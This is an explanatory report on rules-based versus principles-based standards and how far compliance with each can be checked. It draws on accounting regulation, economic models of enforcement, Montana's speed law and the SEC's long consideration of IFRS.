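# Principles-based and rules-based standards, and how far compliance with each can be checked

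## What are rules and principles, and when can a standard be checked?

Rules and principles are two ways of writing a requirement. A rule specifies in advance what people must or must not do, such as "do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour", so applying it takes little judgment. A principle states a general aim or quality of conduct, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", and leaves people to work out how it applies in each case. Lawmakers, regulators and professional bodies have argued for decades over which form to use, because each has its own weakness. People can game a precise rule by following its letter but not its purpose. A general principle is harder to game, but an outsider may also find it hard to tell whether anyone has complied with it.

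Much of the evidence comes from accounting and financial regulation. US accounting standards have a reputation for detailed rules, and the international standards that many other countries use have one for principles. The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) built its regime around principles in the years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The companies developing the most capable AI systems now face the same choice between rules and principles when they write frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply.

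Many legal theorists call a principle a "standard", while accountants use "standard" for the whole body of requirements on a topic, as the law professor Cunningham (2007) notes in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems"*. The accountants' usage is more convenient here, so in this report a standard is any written requirement or set of requirements, whether it consists of rules, principles or both.

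### From the bright line to the bare principle

A bright line is a rule with a sharp threshold, usually a number. If the speed limit is 55, a driver doing 56 has broken it, whatever the weather. Several devices fall between a bright line and a bare principle. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, treats some of them as choices about legal status, in which a drafter can make a provision binding, offer it only as guidance, or turn it into a safe harbour.

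Suppose the law requires drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. A government leaflet that recommends 40 miles per hour on wet roads is guidance, which helps drivers apply the principle but is not binding. A clause that treats anyone driving below 45 in daylight as driving reasonably is a safe harbour. A driver doing 50 is outside the safe harbour, but has broken the law only if 50 was unreasonable. A hybrid standard states a principle and adds rules, thresholds or guidance for applying it. Cunningham's example is a law that requires motorists to drive at a reasonable speed but never above 35 miles per hour.

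A company's managers prepare a balance sheet, which lists what the company owns and owes on a given day, and an income statement, which shows what it earned over a period. An auditor from an outside accounting firm then examines both and gives an opinion. Managers and auditors apply requirements written by an accounting standard-setter. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP), and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can overturn the FASB's standards but has rarely done so.

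The auditor's opinion mixes principles and rules. Benston, Bromwich and Wagenhofer (2006), in *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, point out that a typical American opinion declares that the accounts "present fairly" the company's position, in conformity with GAAP. Fair presentation is a principle, but the US auditing profession defined it by reference to GAAP. An auditor who has checked the accounts against GAAP's detailed requirements has therefore, for nearly all purposes, also checked them for fairness.

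An older US accounting standard on mergers let a company use a method called "pooling of interests", which often produced higher reported profits, only if the deal met twelve criteria. Almost all of these criteria were bright lines. For example, according to the SEC staff, a company that acquired 90% of another through an exchange of stock could qualify for pooling, but one that acquired 89% could not.

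Kabureck (2016), then a member of the IASB, wrote this bare principle as an illustration: companies shall charge employee stock options to expense over the period in which employees earn them. He thought it needed "considerable development" and expanded it to about a hundred words. Under the longer version, the company must value the options on the day it grants them, spread the cost evenly until the employee's right to them becomes final, and value them again if the terms change. This version contains no numerical threshold, and an accountant would still call it a principle, but it leaves much less open than the original sentence.

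For this reason most writers place provisions on a continuum. Cunningham reviews methods that sort them by whether people learn the content before or after they act, by how general or abstract the wording is, and by how much discretion they leave to whoever applies them. Each method fails in some cases. Sentencing guidelines, for instance, move discretion from judges to the prosecutors who choose the charge. Cunningham settles on relative vagueness as the one quality that all these methods track, but concedes that it is an imperfect measure.

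### The SEC's three types

The best-known attempt to divide this continuum into regions came out of the Enron scandal. Enron, an American energy company, had used transactions that met the technical requirements of US GAAP but violated their intent. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress ordered a study of whether the United States should adopt principles-based accounting, and the SEC (2003) published its staff's study the following July.

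The SEC staff distinguished three types of standard:

- **Rules-based** standards have bright-line tests, many exceptions and a great deal of detail, some of it contradictory. The staff's examples included the standard on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate), which began with nine exceptions to its own scope and had gathered over 800 pages of guidance.
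- **Principles-only** standards give little or no help in applying them. US companies once had to record a loss when a long-lived asset such as a factory was "impaired", with no guidance on how to tell.
- **Objectives-oriented** standards state the accounting objective, give enough detail for consistent application, allow few exceptions and avoid percentage tests.

The staff recommended objectives-oriented standards, and the FASB agreed a year later, according to IAS Plus' *FASB response on principles-based accounting* (2004).

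The staff's observation that detailed rules still require judgment is more useful than the classification itself. An accountant facing many exceptions has to judge which one a transaction falls under, and this takes attention away from whether the accounts show what really happened. The staff also suggested that an objectives-oriented standard might need less judgment than either of the other types, but they acknowledged that nobody could test the reform directly before adopting it.

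Benston and colleagues found the middle category unsatisfying. They called the staff's list of desirable features a "wish list" that any standard-setter would accept, and complained that it didn't specify how much detail such a standard should contain. The criticism is fair, because "enough detail, but not too much" describes a good standard without explaining how to write one. The two outer categories are clearer, because a reader can recognise them from a standard's text.

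### Can a whole system be rules-based?

In 2003, the SEC staff rejected the view that US GAAP as a whole is rules-based and IFRS as a whole is principles-based, which is how newspapers and politicians describe them. The staff thought many American standards were already close to the type they preferred. They described many of the international standards of the time as rules-based, and others as so general that they were principles-only.

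Cunningham went further and argued that nobody can label a large system rules-based or principles-based. One would have to count its rules and principles and also know how people apply them, since a judge can turn a rule into something like a principle by reading it for its purpose, or do the reverse by reading literally. Provisions also change one another's meaning. A posted speed limit of 55, for example, also indicates what speed is reasonable on that stretch of road. Nor is it useful to ask whether American insider trading law is rules-based, because it combines a mechanical rule, which makes company insiders hand over profits from purchases and sales within six months of each other, with a broad ban on fraud that courts have extended to trading on secret information.

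Cunningham's preferred explanation for the labels' popularity is competition among jurisdictions. On this account, the promoters of IFRS, the judges of Delaware and the securities regulators of British Columbia all wanted to make their own systems attractive, and calling them "principles-based" made them sound better than rival systems.

Black accepts much of this. Counting the principles in a rulebook reveals little about how a regime behaves, so Black distinguishes two meanings of "principles-based regulation". In formal principles-based regulation, broad principles dominate the rulebook and the detailed provisions flow from them. Substantive principles-based regulation concerns how supervisors work. In Black (2010), *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, its features include repeated discussion between regulator and firm about what a requirement is for, enforcement that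 responds to the firm's attitude, and reliance on the firm's internal controls. A regime can have some of these features without the others.

Regulation can be principles-based in form or in substance alone, partly because regulators often do not write the text they enforce. British Columbia is the clearest case of substance without form. Its legislature passed a principles-based securities law in 2004, but the government never brought it into force. The province's securities commission changed how it monitored firms and enforced the law anyway, and so, in Black's account, delivered principles-based regulation without the principles. The opposite happens when a rulebook is full of principles but regulators or courts interpret them so rigidly that firms go back to ticking boxes. Heavy and unpredictable punishment has a similar effect, because firms then take the most cautious reading. The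 FSA combined eleven broad principles with a handbook of several thousand pages.

The labels "rules-based" and "principles-based" work for single provisions, though the difference is a matter of degree. For whole systems, Cunningham allows looser descriptions such as "rules-heavy" and "principles-heavy", but warns that nobody has built the tools to measure either. US GAAP can reasonably be called more rules-heavy than IFRS in this loose sense, but that label alone is not enough to predict how a given company's accountants, auditors and regulators will behave.

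### When can an outsider check compliance?

The distinction between rules and principles overlaps with the distinction between standards that can be checked and those that can't, but the two are different. As a working definition, a standard is checkable if an outsider can obtain the relevant facts, competent assessors with the same facts reach the same verdict, and someone other than the firm has the final say on what the standard means. A standard can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. Scholars have written about each condition, but this report combines them for convenience, and "checkable" in this sense is not an established term.

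Even a precisely worded rule can be checked only by someone with access to the facts. Black gives a hypothetical bright-line rule that stockbrokers must execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. Two assessors with the broker's order records would agree on whether it complied, and the regulator could settle any dispute over what counts as a business day. The regulator can demand those records, but a journalist or a rival firm has no access to them and so cannot check compliance. Anyone who claims that a standard can be checked therefore has to specify who can check it.

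Montana's speed law in the late 1990s gave assessors no shared way to judge compliance, even when they had the facts. The state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, and made it an offence to drive faster than was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. In March 1996 an officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a sports car at 85 miles per hour, as the local outlet Explore Big Sky recounts. The officer knew the speed and the courts could rule on the law, but there was no common measure of what was "reasonable". The Montana Supreme Court sided with Stanko in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), and in a companion case (Montana Supreme Court, 1998) it repeated the holding that this part of the law was "void for vagueness on its face". The vote was 4–3, and the majority objected that the phrase meant different things to different people, according to Truck News' *Montana looks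 for a quick solution on speed limits*.

The state's attorney general then asked for fixed limits. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets limits of 80 miles per hour on interstate highways outside the larger urban areas and 70 by day on most other public roads. Drivers must still keep to a speed that is "reasonable and prudent" for the weather and the road, according to the guide *Montana's Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties*, so Montana now combines fixed rules with a principle.

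Vague wording does not always produce this kind of disagreement. The main American competition statute bans any conspiracy "in restraint of trade". That wording is very open, but Cunningham observes that a shared understanding of it has given the statute some of the quality of a rule. Black argues more generally that certainty comes from agreement among the people who read and apply a provision. Precision helps to create that agreement up to a point, but further detail brings gaps and contradictions, and competent readers start to differ again.

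The condition that people most easily overlook is who has the last word on what a standard means. Imagine a haulage company that pledges to keep its lorries below 55 miles per hour, publishes the satellite record of every journey, and reserves the right to interpret its own pledge. One lorry reaches 62, and the company announces that the pledge refers to average speed over a whole trip. Outside readers all have the facts and agree that the lorry broke the limit, but none of them can overrule the company. According to Black, the outcome of a dispute over a principle ultimately depends on the approach of its final arbiter, which is why the "battle for interpretive control" matters so much. The legal scholar Bratton (2004) opposed a quick American move to principles in accounting on similar grounds. Bratton argued that nobody in the US system was plausibly placed to apply principles independently,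 and that firms that have captured their regulators can read principles however suits them. Bratton preferred to keep the rules, despite their flaws, until the institutions improved.

A standard can meet all three tests and still fail to serve its purpose. The merger rule met them: an auditor could confirm the 90% from share records, a second auditor would get the same figure, and the SEC had authority over both. The SEC staff showed the rule's consequences with a simple deal. Company A issues stock worth $1,000 to buy Company B, whose books show net assets of $400. B earns $300 in the following year. If the deal qualifies for pooling, A carries B's assets at their old book value and reports the full $300. If it does not, A must record the assets at the price it paid and write off the extra $600 over six years, or $100 a year, so it reports $200, even though B's business and cash flows are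 the same in both cases.

Companies therefore spent money and effort arranging their mergers to meet the criteria, and the staff cited evidence that the reported difference affected how investors valued the companies. Every one of these companies could prove that it had complied. Kabureck similarly observes that some of the largest accounting frauds of the preceding fifteen years included transactions that were "models of literal, technical compliance".

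## What do economic and legal theories say about when each form works?

Under either form, someone has to work out what a requirement means for particular facts, and economists ask who should do that work and when. Most later writers start from the answer in Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers do the work before anyone acts if they write a rule, but leave most of it to officials and courts afterwards if they write a principle (Kaplow's "standard"). A rule therefore takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to study the activity and settle the details in advance. A principle takes more work to apply, because every firm that wants to comply and every official who checks has to repeat part of that study.

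### The break-even number of cases

Suppose a regulator can write a rule for R dollars or a principle for S dollars, and that each case then costs r under the rule and s under the principle. A case here means any occasion on which someone has to work out what the requirement demands, so its cost includes a firm's legal advice as well as an official's time. Over n cases the rule costs R + rn in total and the principle costs S + sn. The rule is cheaper when R + rn < S + sn. If the principle costs more per case (s > r), this rearranges to:

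n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and a principle costs $2 million, while each case costs $5,000 under the rule and $25,000 under the principle. The rule costs $8 million more to write but saves $20,000 per case, so it is cheaper overall after 400 cases.

| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10.5 million | $4.5 million |
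| 400 | $12 million | $12 million |
| 1,000 | $15 million | $27 million |

On this argument, lawmakers should write rules for conduct that happens often and in much the same way, such as driving on a motorway, and principles for conduct that is rare or varied. The choice also depends on how long the rule lasts. At 100 cases a year, the rule in the example takes four years to break even. If the industry changes so fast that the regulator has to write a new rule every two years, at full cost each time, the principle stays cheaper.

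Precedent also makes the principle cheaper to apply. If court decisions in the first 100 cases settle what it means, and later cases cost only $5,000 each, the principle has become a rule that nobody had to write in advance. The rule that was written in advance would remain $6 million more expensive in total, however many cases followed.

Kaplow distinguishes when lawmakers fix the content of a law from how detailed that content is. People who complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct tend to be comparing a simple rule with a complex principle. If a rule set a different speed limit for each combination of weather, traffic and vehicle, and a court applying "reasonable speed" considered only the weather, the rule would fit the circumstances better than the principle. Kaplow's later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), also treats the precision of a law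 and the choice between the two forms as separate topics.

The cost comparison assumes that whoever applies the requirement can get the facts by paying r or s and then reaches the right answer, which is most of what makes a standard checkable. A regulator who wants to know whether a factory took "reasonable" precautions has to find out what further precautions would have cost. The factory's managers know this best, but they have a motive to exaggerate. If the regulator cannot learn the true cost at any price, s cannot be set at $25,000 or any other number, and the formula gives no useful answer.

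### Enforcement when only the firm knows the facts

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) models this problem. An entrepreneur with no capital has a project that needs an investment of 1 (say $1 million), and wants to sell the firm to investors who will fund the project. If it succeeds, a type A project pays 2 and a type B project pays 1.5. Either pays nothing if it fails. Only the entrepreneur knows the project's type and its chance of success.

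Investors break even when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff equals the investment. For an investment of 1, the break-even chance is 1/2 for type A, which pays 2 if it succeeds, and 2/3 for type B, which pays 1.5. A principle such as "give a favourable report only if the project is worth more than it costs" therefore implies a different benchmark for each type, whereas a rule in this model applies the same benchmark to both.

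Any single benchmark leads investors to make the wrong decision on some projects. If the two types are equally common, the best single cutoff is a success chance of about 58%. Investors then never fund a type A project with a 55% chance, although it is worth 1.10, more than it costs. They do fund a type B project with a 60% chance, although it is worth only 0.90. The loss is modest with these payoffs, since the paper's formula for social welfare implies that a 58% cutoff keeps about 97% of the surplus that two correct cutoffs would produce. The principle therefore offers little gain here, and a small disadvantage in enforcement could cancel it out.

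Events in the model run in this order:

1. The regulator chooses a rule or a principle and sets the benchmark or benchmarks.
2. The entrepreneur, knowing the project, reports that it is above or below the benchmark.
3. Investors buy the firm after a favourable report, at a price that reflects how far they trust such reports, and refuse to buy after an unfavourable one.
4. The regulator investigates a random share of the firms that reported favourably, and fines any that fell short in proportion to the shortfall.

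The entrepreneur always wants to report favourably, and will do so falsely whenever the sale price exceeds the expected fine (the chance of an investigation times the fine). Some projects below the benchmark therefore always receive favourable reports, so the regulator sets a stricter benchmark than the one it wants to enforce. Suppose it investigates one favourable report in five and fines the entrepreneur 0.1 for each percentage point of shortfall. To stop entrepreneurs from reporting favourably on projects below 0.58, it has to set the benchmark at about 0.75.

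An investigator enforcing a rule needs to learn only the project's chance of success. Enforcing a principle costs more because the investigator must also establish the project's type. A regulator with a fixed budget can therefore investigate fewer firms under a principle, so the threat of investigation deters each entrepreneur less.

The better form then depends on the size of the fines. If fines are low, the regulator has to set the strictest possible benchmark for both types. The principle then treats every project exactly as the rule does but costs more to enforce, so the rule is better. If fines are high, the principle is better because it lets the regulator bring both types to their correct cutoffs, so that investors fund every project worth funding and no others. The rule can't do this with a single benchmark. If fines are intermediate, the regulator can get type A entrepreneurs to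 the right cutoff, but type B entrepreneurs still misreport too much. The principle is then better if finding out a project's type adds little to the cost of an investigation. Otherwise, the rule is better until fines rise further, because it is a stronger deterrent.

Schantl and Wagenhofer then let investigators make mistakes about a project's type. An entrepreneur with a type A project may meet the correct benchmark and still pay a fine because the investigator mistook the project for type B. As fines grow, entrepreneurs of both types protect themselves by obeying the stricter benchmark, and very large fines in effect turn the principle back into a rule. If investigators identify the type correctly more than three-quarters of the time, a principle works best with substantial but not extreme penalties. The same mathematics applies when the investigator knows the facts but interprets a vague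 standard differently from the firm.

A further version replaces the two types with a continuous range, and investigators can tell only which half of the range a project falls in. The regulator can then enforce one benchmark for each half. The resulting standard is a hybrid, because it treats projects uniformly within each half but differently across the two. Schantl and Wagenhofer see this as a case for separate industry standards, for instance for banks, insurers and exploration companies. They also doubt that one set of standards such as IFRS suits every country, since countries differ in how well they detect and punish breaches.

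The model's principle is simpler than most real ones because everyone can work out what it requires and the regulator makes the final decision. The paper concedes in a footnote that, with only two types of project, two rules would have the same effect. The model is therefore more informative about the cost of obtaining facts than about disputes over meaning. In an extension where everyone can see a project's type, checking the principle costs no more than checking the rule, and the principle is better whenever penalties are high enough to enforce it at all. Disclosure by firms achieves the same result only if it is honest. If firms can lie without consequence, every entrepreneur claims to have a type A project.

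### Evidence, judgment and sceptical investors

An entrepreneur in that model can lie about a project but can't change what an investigator finds. In a model by Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue, managers can do both. The model, which Chicago Booth Review's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* (2016) summarises, includes a company, an auditor, a standard-setter and investors. A pure rule relies on measurable evidence and is easy to enforce, but managers have a reason to arrange the evidence so that it passes. A pure principle lets professionals consider everything, including what nobody can measure, but managers can bias their judgment, which in the model they do by paying off the auditor.

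The best standard in their model uses a rule to block a favourable report when the measurable evidence is weak, and leaves the decision to the auditor's judgment when the evidence is strong. For example, a company can't record revenue from a sale without a signed contract and proof of delivery, whatever its managers believe about the customer. If it has both documents, the auditor still has to judge whether the sale is genuine. This arrangement limits the harm a corrupted auditor can do. Managers almost always want the favourable report, so they would have reason to corrupt an auditor who could override weak evidence. Letting the auditor only veto reports is safer, because even if managers neutralise the veto, the result is no worse than under the rule alone.

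Gao, Sapra and Xue find that the best mix moves towards principles when auditors are harder to compromise and when tampering with evidence costs managers more. In both their model and Schantl and Wagenhofer's, stronger enforcement improves the case for principles. Bratton's advice to keep America's accounting rules until its institutions improved follows the same logic.

Investors can partly discipline managers. Konvalinka, Penno and Stecher (2020), in *A Theory of Principles-Based Classification*, study how a company divides its income and costs into recurring items, which investors expect to continue, and one-off items. Neither US GAAP nor IFRS sets a numerical test for this. The model's principle requires only that every item a company calls recurring be more persistent than every item it calls one-off. Managers would like to call all good items recurring and all bad ones one-off, but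 the company has to use the same cutoff for both. Investors know what managers want, so they assume the worst that the report allows. Managers therefore choose the cutoff that makes this worst reading as good as possible.

In this comparison, the principle can give investors more information than even an ideal rule with the best possible fixed cutoff and perfect, costless enforcement. A fixed cutoff shows only whether each item is above or below a line, while a cutoff that the company chose to suit its own items also gives information about their order. In the best case, where the report reveals the full order, investors' pricing error is the same under both forms when the company has seven transactions. The error under the principle is a third larger with five transactions and 27% smaller with ten. Konvalinka and colleagues argue that the principle's advantage holds more widely for companies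 with a reasonable number of transactions. They assume, though, that an auditor or regulator makes companies respect the ordering, so an outsider with access to the facts still has to check the ordering.

### Precision and legal certainty

Economists usually model a rule as a number and so take its precision for granted. Lawyers have examined precision more closely. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) begins with contradictory complaints about American agencies. A state judge had barred a liquor licensing board from refusing licences until it wrote rules explaining its vague "public interest" test. A federal court had found that the Federal Communications Commission applied its broadcasting rules too inflexibly and ordered it to consider requests for exemption.

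Diver separates precision into three qualities. A requirement is transparent if its words have a clear meaning that everyone accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a situation without much effort, and congruent if following it produces the behaviour its drafters wanted. A 55 mph limit is transparent and accessible, but not very congruent, because 55 is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is congruent, but drivers disagree about its meaning. A forty-page table of limits for every combination of rain, load and tyre wear could be transparent and congruent, but it would not be accessible, because no driver could use it. Improving one quality often damages another, so a drafter asked only for "more precision" won't know what to change.

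The Australian regulation scholar John Braithwaite (2002) argued in *Rules and Principles* that rules give people more certainty about where they stand only under some conditions, although many lawyers assume they do so generally. Rules give more certainty when the regulated activity is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but principles can give more when it is complex, changing and backed by large economic interests. He and Valerie Braithwaite had already questioned the reliability of precise rules in a study of nursing-home inspection.

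Tax law shows how precise rules can together produce uncertainty. A company with enough money at stake can pay advisers to design a transaction that falls just outside a rule. The tax authority closes the gap with another rule, which companies can avoid in the same way and which may conflict with existing rules. After many rounds, each provision may still be precise, but nobody can predict with confidence how tax law as a whole will treat a large transaction. Picciotto's *Constructing Compliance* describes international taxation as having become a "formalist and technicist process of game-playing" in roughly this way. A small shopkeeper filling in a tax return has no such advisers, and may be well served by the same rules.

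Braithwaite prefers to keep the rules but put them under a binding principle. The rules illustrate the principle, which overrides them when the two conflict. A company can then rely on the rules for ordinary transactions, but can't use their wording to defeat the purpose of the law.

Experience with tax avoidance offers only partial support. Most developed countries have adopted broad provisions or doctrines against transactions that fit the wording of tax law but contradict its purpose. Duff, in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, calls these "notoriously difficult to apply", particularly in common-law countries with a history of detailed tax legislation. Duff still agrees with Braithwaite that combining detailed rules with statements of principle can reduce complexity and increase certainty, because courts can use the statements to see what the rules are for. On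 this view, legislators who add a single sweeping principle to a large rulebook also need to state the purpose of particular parts of the law.

### Where the theories conflict

Braithwaite recommends principles for complex and changing activities. Schantl and Wagenhofer reject the common belief that innovative industries especially need them. They argue that rules may fail to keep up with new kinds of business, but that an investigator who can't tell one new kind of transaction from another can't apply a principle properly either.

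Both arguments are sound on their own assumptions. Schantl and Wagenhofer assume that an entrepreneur can misreport a project but can't redesign it to pass the test, so rules in their model never weaken as people find ways around them. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that people can get around real rules this way. Braithwaite's argument depends on regulators and judges understanding complicated transactions well enough to see what they are for. It is the stronger argument when a regulator has such people and firms redesign their deals faster than it can redraft its rules. A regulator with few experts and small fines will do badly with a principle, however fast the industry changes.

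Kaplow's and Braithwaite's theories also lead to opposite conclusions about an activity like income tax. Its vast number of cases favors rules under Kaplow's theory, but it is also complex, changing and lucrative to avoid, which favors principles under Braithwaite's. Kaplow's formula can account for this objection. If gaming forces the authority to write its rule three times, the writing cost rises from $10 million to $30 million. If the longer rules also raise the cost of a case from $5,000 to $15,000, the break-even point moves from 400 cases to 2,800. Once a case costs as much under the rules as under the principle, the rules never recover their extra writing cost. These costs need not rise for ordinary wages, which employees can seldom rearrange, so rules can remain cheaper for most taxpayers while a principle suits the few who can afford to design their own transactions.

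The theories are hardest to reconcile on punishment. In Schantl and Wagenhofer's model, a principle works only if penalties are high enough to make up for less frequent investigations. Duff, however, sees a problem with tax authorities escalating sanctions to enforce their own reading of an unclear law before a court has confirmed it. A principle may therefore need heavier penalties than a rule to deter violations, while giving the authority a weaker justification for imposing them.

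## Why did the United States keep its own accounting standards instead of adopting IFRS?

The SEC spent years considering IFRS for American companies and never formally rejected it. Some objections were that IFRS is shorter and more general than US GAAP. But most of the obstacles were unrelated to the level of detail: switching would be expensive, many American laws refer to US GAAP, and the United States would lose control over who writes its standards.

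### From the Norwalk agreement to the 2012 report

In September 2002, the FASB and the IASB met in Norwalk, Connecticut, and agreed to make their standards compatible, a project they called convergence. Two months earlier, Congress had ordered a study of principles-based accounting. In that study, the SEC staff called US GAAP the most complete and well-developed set of accounting standards in the world, an assessment that gave little support for replacing it.

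Until 2007, a foreign company that listed its shares in the United States and did not use US GAAP had to publish a reconciliation showing what its profit and equity would have been under US GAAP. That year, the SEC voted unanimously to drop this requirement for companies that use IFRS exactly as the IASB issues it, but kept it for those using any other foreign standards. American companies still had to use US GAAP.

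The SEC then considered whether American companies should switch too. In November 2008 it proposed a "roadmap" under which it might decide in 2011 whether to require IFRS from 2014. In February 2010 the commissioners unanimously endorsed the goal of a single global set of standards and ordered their staff to carry out a work plan. In its *Commission Statement in Support of Convergence and Global Accounting Standards* (2010), the SEC still expected to decide in 2011, but under the new timetable no company would have to use IFRS before 2015, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *The SEC's IFRS Work Plan* (2010).

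The SEC made no decision in 2011. Its staff published their final report on 13 July 2012 but made no recommendation. Minke-Girard (2012), an accountant at the SEC, explained in *Remarks Before the 2012 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments* that the work plan was never meant to answer the fundamental question of whether a move to IFRS would benefit American investors, and that the commissioners would need further analysis before deciding. The SEC has not since allowed American companies to replace US GAAP with IFRS in their filings. Because it never issued a decision with reasons, the staff's findings are the best official evidence of the obstacles to adoption.

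### Objections to the wording of IFRS

Hamilton (2012) reports in *SEC Staff Issues Report on Incorporating IFRS into US Financial Reporting System* that the SEC staff, like their predecessors in 2003, found both rules and principles in each set of standards. The staff did not treat the choice of standards as one between rules and principles. The FASB had also begun to issue standards that stated objectives and required more judgment.

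They reported that accountants and investors around the world generally regarded IFRS as high quality, but they also found that it gave little guidance on insurance, oil and mining, or businesses whose prices a public authority sets, such as electricity utilities. US GAAP had gaps too, though Americans thought those in IFRS were larger. Such gaps are a different problem from general principles, because they leave an accountant with nothing to interpret.

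The IASB left out some of the missing detail deliberately, because it prefers requirements that apply to every industry. US GAAP has special guidance for many industries, and the SEC staff wanted to keep it until the IASB had studied each one. In a reply published that October, staff of the IFRS Foundation (2012), the private non-profit body that oversees the IASB, argued that a building held for rent should get the same accounting whether its owner is a property company or a manufacturer. They also pointed out that an SEC advisory committee had recommended in 2008 that the United States eliminate most industry guidance.

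The foundation's staff replied that where IFRS has gaps, a company can often keep using its national standard, as Australian insurers did. This solves the insurer's problem but can make companies harder for investors to compare, because two insurers in different countries may both comply with IFRS while using different methods. The staff accepted that this was "not an ideal solution".

Someone also has to settle what general wording means. The IFRS Interpretations Committee does this for the IASB, and people in the United States and abroad told the SEC staff that it should deal with problems sooner. The IFRS Foundation agreed and said it had already reformed the committee. The SEC staff also read a sample of IFRS accounts. They concluded that the companies generally appeared to comply, but that practice varied too much around the world, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC report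 offers detailed look at IFRS* (2012).

Enforcement was one of the hardest subjects for the SEC staff to assess, because they had little direct knowledge of how auditors examined IFRS accounts. Over 350 foreign companies were filing such accounts with the SEC, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors in the United States, had looked at only a limited number of the audits. It found no problems unique to IFRS. The staff also considered early experience with the FASB's newer, less detailed standards, and wrote that such standards "are not necessarily problematic in their auditability or enforceability". This is some evidence that outsiders can check compliance with principles, but the sample of audits was small, and the staff concluded only that less detailed standards need not cause problems.

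The foundation's staff added that the SEC would remain solely responsible for enforcing IFRS in the United States, so adopting IFRS would not have let American companies interpret their own requirements. But the IASB could do little about a foreign regulator that enforced the same standards loosely.

### Cost and American law

Many companies told the SEC staff that fully adopting IFRS could be one of their largest accounting expenses ever. About 10,000 companies filed reports with the SEC, and most of their employees knew little or nothing about IFRS. Small companies with no foreign operations were more worried than global ones, which already competed with companies that used IFRS.

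The foundation's staff replied with figures from countries that had switched. In a Canadian study of 146 companies, 66% of respondents had budgeted less than C$500,000 for the transition. In a Brazilian survey, 77% put the cost below US$1 million. Smaller European companies spent an estimated 0.31% of a year's turnover on the switch and 0.06% on recurring costs. These figures make the American companies' fears look exaggerated, although the foundation had an interest in the outcome and the Canadian figures were budgeted rather than actual costs.

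Adopting IFRS might also have benefited the United States less than other countries. A country whose standards only local investors understand gains a great deal from adopting ones that foreign investors understand too. The foundation's staff conceded that the United States, whose standards already had a solid reputation, might gain less in the short term. They also complained, with some justification, that the SEC staff had not analysed the benefits at all.

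Switching to IFRS would also have been legally difficult, because federal and state laws, regulations and private contracts refer to US GAAP throughout. A bank loan, for instance, may require the borrower to keep its debts below three times its profit as measured under US GAAP. If the accounting standards changed, the borrower could breach this requirement without borrowing any more money.

The best-known conflict concerned the "last in, first out" method of valuing inventory, or LIFO. Suppose an oil dealer buys one barrel for $60 and another for $80, then sells one for $100. Under LIFO, the dealer treats the $80 barrel as the one sold and reports a profit of $20. Under the "first in, first out" method, the $60 barrel counts as sold and the profit is $40. IFRS bans LIFO, and US tax law lets a company use LIFO for tax only if it also uses it in its reports to shareholders. Adopting IFRS would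 therefore double this dealer's taxable profit unless Congress or the tax authorities changed the rules.

The SEC staff regarded LIFO as a tax policy issue, but they still counted it as part of the overall decision. The foundation's staff noted that other countries had kept the references to national standards in their laws and declared IFRS equivalent to those standards. The SEC staff favoured a similar solution, in which US GAAP would keep its name but incorporate the content of IFRS.

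### Control over the standard-setter

The SEC could have made the IASB's standards directly binding on American companies, but the vast majority of commenters opposed this. The IASB writes standards for many countries and has no mandate to put any one of them first, so the SEC staff thought the United States might need a way to protect its own markets.

As a safeguard, they preferred endorsement by the FASB, which would examine each new international standard and add the "vast majority" to US GAAP unchanged. It could modify a standard or fill a gap to protect American investors. Robert Herz, a former FASB chairman, predicted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Still in flux* (2012) that the SEC would eventually choose something like this.

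The support for endorsement suggests that control and cost mattered more than the vagueness of IFRS. American accountants would have ended up applying most of the same general wording under endorsement as under outright adoption, but endorsement would have changed who could refuse or amend that wording and spread the cost over a longer period.

The foundation did not object to endorsement itself, since most countries that use IFRS have some version of it. Its staff called endorsement a "sovereignty circuit-breaker" that stops international requirements from automatically becoming national law. But they wanted the FASB to make very few changes, because each American exception would encourage other countries to make their own.

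Funding was harder to resolve. The SEC staff reported that the IFRS Foundation expected about a quarter of its 2012 income to come from seven of the largest accounting firms, whose clients have to follow the IASB's standards. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies that issue securities to pay fees that fund the national standard-setter. The SEC could not raise money for a private foundation, and it might have needed approval from Congress to contribute its own.

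The foundation's staff pointed out that the United States was partly responsible for the problem. Americans held 20–25% of the seats on the foundation's bodies, but American sources provided less than 10% of the contributions from countries. A share based on the size of the US economy would have been about £4.3 million in 2012, but the foundation expected only £1.3 million. A larger American contribution would have reduced the dependence on accounting firms that worried the SEC staff.

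### Convergence after 2012

Hans Hoogervorst, the IASB's chairman, responded to the SEC staff's report by saying that "the era of convergence is coming to an end". In October, the IFRS Foundation's staff warned that the two sets of standards might move apart again if the United States did not commit to IFRS. The boards still had three large joint projects to finish, on revenue, leases and financial instruments such as loans.

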